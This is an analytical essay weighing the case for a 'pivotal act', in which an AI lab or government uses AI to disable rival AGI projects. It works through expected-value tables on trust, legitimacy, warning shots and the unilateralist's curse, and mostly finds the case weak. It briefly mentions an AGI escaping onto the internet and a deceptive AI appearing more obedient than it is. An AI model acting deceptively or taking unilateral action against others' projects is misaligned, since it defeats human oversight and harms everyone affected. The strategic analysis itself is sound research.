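A pivotal act need not be the work of a company, and one defender argued that nothing about it is inherently unilateral. The defender thought that governments could not enforce a moratorium for as long as alignment research would need with their existing tools, but that a limited AI could give them better ones. A sceptic answered that it was hard to imagine even one American agency agreeing to such an operation, let alone the United States and the European Union. The sceptic thought that most people with influence over the world's future would still be taken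 by surprise, and that trust would collapse.

Government backing would reduce the loss of trust at home, especially if a legislature had approved it, but could increase the loss abroad. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a hypothetical American state project that outpaces China and keeps control of its AI, but never achieves superintelligence or a decisive weapon. The balance of power hardly changes, yet Beijing condemns the project as a bid for monopoly and a severe escalation. In that case, the world would lose much of the trust at stake without getting a pivotal act.

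A government might not accept a laboratory's conditions either. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic because it did not want a supplier that might reserve the right to judge how the military used its AI. A company willing to act only in what it considered an emergency would be reserving the right to make a far larger judgement.

Critch has his own proposal for emergencies. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* he separates two ideas:

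- **Idea A** is that humanity should develop ways of disabling hardware in an emergency, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible nation is developing one unsafely.
- **Idea B** is that the teams developing AGI should be the ones planning to build those capabilities.

He accepts Idea A and rejects Idea B, so he does not object to emergency powers in themselves. An AI company would be threatening its own competitors, and would benefit from deciding that their work had become an emergency. It would probably also use its own AGI to intervene, which adds the risk that the AGI is deceptive. A public body could operate under published rules and outside supervision, with no product to sell.

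Idea A would still frighten some people, since a country that Critch's public body considered irresponsible would see it as a threat. Yudkowsky also thinks governments could never create such a body. If he is right, the defender can say that a willing laboratory is the only emergency service available. But a laboratory worried about emergencies could first help governments prepare for them, which would increase trust instead of using it up.

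### What willingness costs

The cost of willingness falls on every future in which others learn of it, including the many in which the actor never gets the chance to do anything. The benefit comes only if it does. Take the attempt with a net gain of 0.028, and suppose that the actor has a 5% chance of ever being in position. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that its willingness becomes known, and that this would lower *q₀* by 0.01. The expected gain and cost are

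0.05 × 0.028 = 0.0014

0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005

The willingness therefore does more than three times as much harm as good, even though the attempt itself would be worth making. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, which describes a public norm that several laboratories adopt.

| Assumption | Expected gain | Expected cost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.0014 | 0.0050 | −0.0036 |
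| 25% chance of being in position | 0.0070 | 0.0050 | +0.0020 |
| 10% chance that the willingness becomes known | 0.0014 | 0.0010 | +0.0004 |
| 50% chance that the attempt succeeds | 0.0130 | 0.0050 | +0.0080 |
| Public norm, with a 25% chance that some adherent is in position | 0.0070 | 0.0100 | −0.0030 |

The expected benefit of being willing to act in an emergency equals the expected harm from lost trust when the chance of being in position to act reaches about 18%. Only a laboratory near the front of the race could plausibly claim a chance that high, and rivals and governments watch such a laboratory most closely. If nobody could ever infer the willingness, it would not reduce trust. Such secrecy is easiest to imagine for an actor that has never discussed the question, but rivals might suspect even that actor once they saw what its AI could do.

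The defender's best case is the fourth row. A laboratory that really could disable every competing project should have a better than 10% chance of succeeding, and 22% would be enough to break even if the other figures stayed the same. But the stricter the test for being in position, the less likely any laboratory is to pass it. If the chance of success were 50% but the chance of being in position were only 1%, the expected gain would be 0.0026, about half the cost.

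A smaller loss of trust would also help. If disclosure lowers *q₀* by less than about 0.003, willingness at least breaks even. A drop that small might be realistic for acts that leave rivals' property alone. One commenter under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* suggested using AGI to create fast-running emulations of human brains, then running thousands of copies of the best thinkers. Rivals would have less to fear from that if they believed the laboratory would stop there.

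Alexander's point about changing one's mind in an emergency implies a larger cost, because *q₀* can be fairly high until then. In the example, *q₀* is 0.05 and disclosure destroys a fifth of it. If today's prospects were 0.3 and disclosure destroyed a fifth of them, the loss would be 0.06 and the expected cost 0.03, more than twenty times the expected gain.

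## Whether the replies can be held together

Defenders often give several of these replies together. Each reply changes one or more numbers in the worked example, so these defenders have to describe one world where all the changes are true. Some of the replies support each other, but others conflict.

### Who would recognise the rescue

The claim that success would earn legitimacy fits badly with the claim that cooperation is doomed. For success to earn legitimacy, governments would have to recognise a benefit they can't see and build something lasting on it, but if cooperation is doomed, it is because those same governments can't recognise a danger or can't act on it together.

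The two claims do not strictly contradict each other, because accepting something that has already happened is easier than negotiating it beforehand. Soares also expects that humanity could take as long as it liked once the danger had passed, and institutions that could not agree on a policy in five years might agree on one in fifty.

But the danger might not have passed. *Against racing to AGI* argues that people might prevent a catastrophic misuse of AI for some time and then suffer it when the technology, the institutions or the people in charge change. Suppose governments have to work together to survive five such dangers after a pivotal act. If they have a 90% chance each time, their chance of surviving all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which is about the value of *v* (the chance of a lasting good outcome after success) in the worked example. At 70% each time, it is 17%. To raise *v* to 0.9,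 they would need about a 98% chance each time, which is hard to reconcile with the defender's claim that governments are hopeless.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), a paper about designing AI that can cooperate, gives two further reasons to doubt that one party can solve a shared problem alone. That party can't foresee the arrangement that will emerge as everyone else adapts, and even a correct solution may lack legitimacy because others had no part in choosing it. A defender can rightly say that an unwelcome solution is better than extinction, but people who resent the solution may still undo it.

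Low trust also makes legitimacy harder to earn, because people would have to believe the actor's account of what it had prevented. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 posed a milder version of this problem, since the public could not check them but officials could confirm the discovery. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the government and the companies issued coordinated statements.

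After a pivotal act, officials could not confirm that a catastrophe would have happened without it. A defender who says that there is too little trust to lose therefore has to explain why people would believe the actor's claim to have prevented one.

### Where the replies support each other

Low trust does make cooperation more likely to fail. Laboratories whose trust is below their threshold will race, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Secrecy then gives each side more reason to distrust the other.

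Two replies that depend on the same fact are not independent. Suppose a defender is 60% sure that trust has run out, and thinks that this would make both replies true. If the replies were independent, the chance that at least one was true would be 84%. Because they depend on the same fact, it is only 60%. The existing cooperation between laboratories, evaluators and governments is evidence against both.

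The conditions that make cooperation difficult may also make a pivotal act difficult. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that if AI improves fairly slowly, preventing others from building AGI will be "risky or bloody". If nobody stops them, AGI will spread to many actors, and the first to attack will probably win. A defender could cite this forecast as a reason to lower *q₀*, the world's prospects under restraint, but it is also a reason to lower *s*, the attempt's chance of success, and to raise *c*, its chance of causing a catastrophe.

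People can also fear AI as much as the defenders do without dismissing cooperation, since MIRI now calls persuading the major powers to halt frontier AI "the most viable path".

### A shock that changes institutions

The defender's best answer is that a shock can enable institutions to do things they could not do before. Governments that can't restrain AI today might be able to after watching one laboratory overpower all the others. On this view, *q₀* describes governments before the shock and *v* after it, so *q₀* could be low while *v* was high.

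*Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) argues against relying on this. In early 2021, Soares had advised people in effective altruism to treat biosecurity after COVID as a practice run for AI, and he thought their efforts had achieved "approximately nothing". A commenter replied that governments had acted strongly on other threats, such as the September 11 attacks, the Y2K computer bug, and the poorly secured nuclear weapons left by the Soviet Union's collapse. The commenter thought governments are more likely to act when a threat affects decision-makers personally, when it does its harm at a definite time, and when policies and influential advisers are ready. A pivotal act would easily meet the first two conditions.

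Yudkowsky and Soares take up the same question in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call the idea of a shock jolting the world into working order "a fantasy". They contrast AI with the Apollo programme, where a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers could find the probable cause and fix it because they already had a nearly working spacecraft and understood its parts.

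Their other example is the American invasion of Iraq, whose government had little to do with the September 11 attacks. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow that government, and the attacks gave them an excuse. Yudkowsky and Soares think politicians might use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence, provided that people in governments around the world had prepared for it. But officials who wanted to nationalise AI or build more of it might also have a plan ready.

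*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists the requirements in more detail. The event must come early enough, be sudden and surprising, and make a strong impression. People must associate it with AI and turn against further AI development, and somebody must have a legitimate policy ready, with well-placed advocates.

A successful pivotal act would probably meet every requirement up to and including people associating it with AI. It is less clear that people would then turn against AI development, since they might blame the actor instead, and governments might want a similar AI for their own defence. Safety researchers would be the policy's natural advocates, but the act might have discredited them.

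The same post lists AI breaking widely used cryptography as a possible warning shot. So far, the main response to the December 2026 discovery has been to replace the vulnerable cryptography faster. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI supported the government's call to do so and moved their own switch up to the first half of 2027. This is sensible, and it is too early to know what else governments will do. But the post warns that work on withstanding a danger can take the place of restraints on AI itself.

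Elmore (2025) argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that an event works as a warning only for people who already know it would confirm that AI is dangerous and who can recognise it quickly. The defender's best answer therefore needs years of explanation and policy work before the act, mostly by people pursuing cooperation. If that work has gone well enough for a shock to succeed, cooperation was probably not hopeless in the first place.

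### The joint arithmetic

Suppose the defender is right about both legitimacy and trust. Success would raise *v* from 0.6 to 0.9, and an exposed failure would do no harm, so *q₁* (the world's prospects after an exposed failure) equals *q₀*. The gain from success is 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.06, and the loss from catastrophe is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The attempt is therefore only as good as restraint, even though both concessions go beyond what the evidence supports.

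To do better than that, the defender has to lower *q₀* as well, and the result then depends on what happens to *v*.

| Claims granted | *v* | *q₀* | *q₁* | Gain from success | Trust cost | Catastrophe cost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success earns legitimacy, and exposure does no harm | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| The same, and cooperation would fail anyway | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.02 | +0.06 |
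| Cooperation would fail anyway, before and after success, and exposure does no harm | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Cooperation would fail anyway, before and after success, and exposure destroys two-thirds of *q₀* | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.04 |

The attempt is clearly worthwhile only in the second row, where governments are almost useless before the act and almost infallible after it.

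In the last two rows, *v* is twice *q₀*, as in the original example. Suppose *v* is always twice *q₀*, because a lasting result also needs cooperation. The gain is then 0.1 × (2*q₀* − *q₀*), or 0.1*q₀*. If an exposed failure destroys two-thirds of *q₀*, the loss is 0.5 × ⅔*q₀* + 0.2*q₀*, or about 0.53*q₀*. Both are proportional to *q₀*, so even if cooperation is almost hopeless, the attempt is worse than restraint and the chance of success needed to break even stays at 37%.

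A success might instead have some value that doesn't depend on cooperation, for example because the actor alone can keep rivals disabled for decades. If *v* is always 0.3 higher than *q₀*, the gain from success is always 0.03, and the attempt is better than restraint when *q₀* is below about 5.6%. This threshold is stricter than the 9.5% found earlier with *v* fixed at 0.6. Assuming a constant gap seems more realistic than assuming that *v* is unaffected by the failure of cooperation or that it falls in exact proportion.

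### The chances of success and catastrophe

Once a defender wins the arguments about legitimacy and trust, the case depends mostly on the actor's competence. With *v* at 0.9, *q₀* at 0.3 and no trust cost, an attempt is better than restraint if 0.6*s* > 0.3*c*, so success must be more than half as likely as catastrophe. The table shows results for different chances of success and catastrophe, with the remaining probability split between exposed and unseen failures in the original ratio of 5 to 2.

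| Chance of success (*s*) | Chance of catastrophe (*c*) | Balance with the original values | Balance with *v* at 0.9 and no trust cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.11 | +0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.13 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.16 | −0.06 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.02 | +0.17 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.04 | +0.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | +0.05 | +0.24 |

With the original values, making the AI safer helps little unless it also makes success more likely, because most of the catastrophes it prevents become exposed failures instead. If exposure did not reduce trust, cutting *c* from 0.20 to 0.05 would turn a break-even attempt into a worthwhile one.

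An actor is likely to get both numbers wrong in ways that make the attempt look better. If its AI is deceiving it, the AI will look more obedient than it is, so the actor will overestimate *s* and underestimate *c*. The actor might believe it is in the fifth row, with a gain of 0.17, when it is in the first.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even actors without such a bias are subject to the unilateralist's curse if several of them can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, compare the problem to an auction. If the bidders' estimates of an item's value are right on average, the winner has probably overestimated it.

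Suppose the original example is correct that an attempt lowers the world's prospects by 0.13, and that several laboratories estimate this effect independently. Their estimates are right on average, but the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.13. A laboratory goes ahead if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error of more than one standard deviation in the attempt's favour. Each laboratory has a 16% chance of such an error, so with *N* laboratories the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 1 − 0.84ᴺ.

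| Laboratories able to act | Chance that at least one goes ahead | Average of the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | −0.13 |
| 2 | 29% | −0.06 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.00 |
| 5 | 58% | +0.02 |
| 10 | 82% | +0.07 |

With five laboratories, a harmful attempt is more likely than not, even though nobody is selfish and the typical estimate is correct. The problem would get worse as the technology spread, which is also why Yudkowsky thinks somebody must act early.

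The example assumes that an attempt would have the same value whoever made it. But one laboratory might have a safer AI than another, so its optimism might be justified. Suppose that half the variation in estimates reflects such differences. A laboratory with an estimate of +0.02 should then move it halfway towards the average of −0.13, to about −0.055, and hold back. It should go ahead only if its first estimate was above +0.13.

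*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* describes how much a rational actor would correct for the problem. In one example, 15 actors are considering an act that is equally likely to be good or bad, and each has private evidence that points the right way 75% of the time. If the act is bad and they all follow their evidence, there is a 99% chance that at least one will go ahead. In the equilibrium the post describes, rational actors take into account that their choice matters only if the other 14 hold back, so an actor with favourable evidence goes ahead only about 15% of the time. The chance that someone carries out a bad act then falls to about 43%, while a majority vote would reduce it to about 2%.

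A secret project can't hold such a vote without revealing itself. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an actor could instead imagine the vote and go ahead only if it expected that most of those able to act would approve. They also see a case for including everybody the act would affect in the imagined vote. For a pivotal act, that is nearly everyone alive. An actor that expected most people to approve would have much less reason not to ask them.

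*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, and that lone actors such as Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler have done much good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may favour people who act alone, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War, probably against the judgement of most people with access to them. But they also suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. Past successes are also weak evidence about acts that nobody can undo. A commenter under the objection noted that most past inventors affected only when an invention arrived, because somebody else would soon have made it, whereas some inventions now could end humanity or bring it to safety.

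A better rejoinder for the defender is that the curse also affects restraint. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that the least cautious developer may decide how AI turns out, and cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Treaties can have the reverse problem, since one country that underrates an agreement may be able to block it. These are good reasons to lower *q₀*. But reckless rivals do not make an actor's judgement of its own AI more accurate, so the actor should still lower its estimate of *s* and raise its estimate of *c*.
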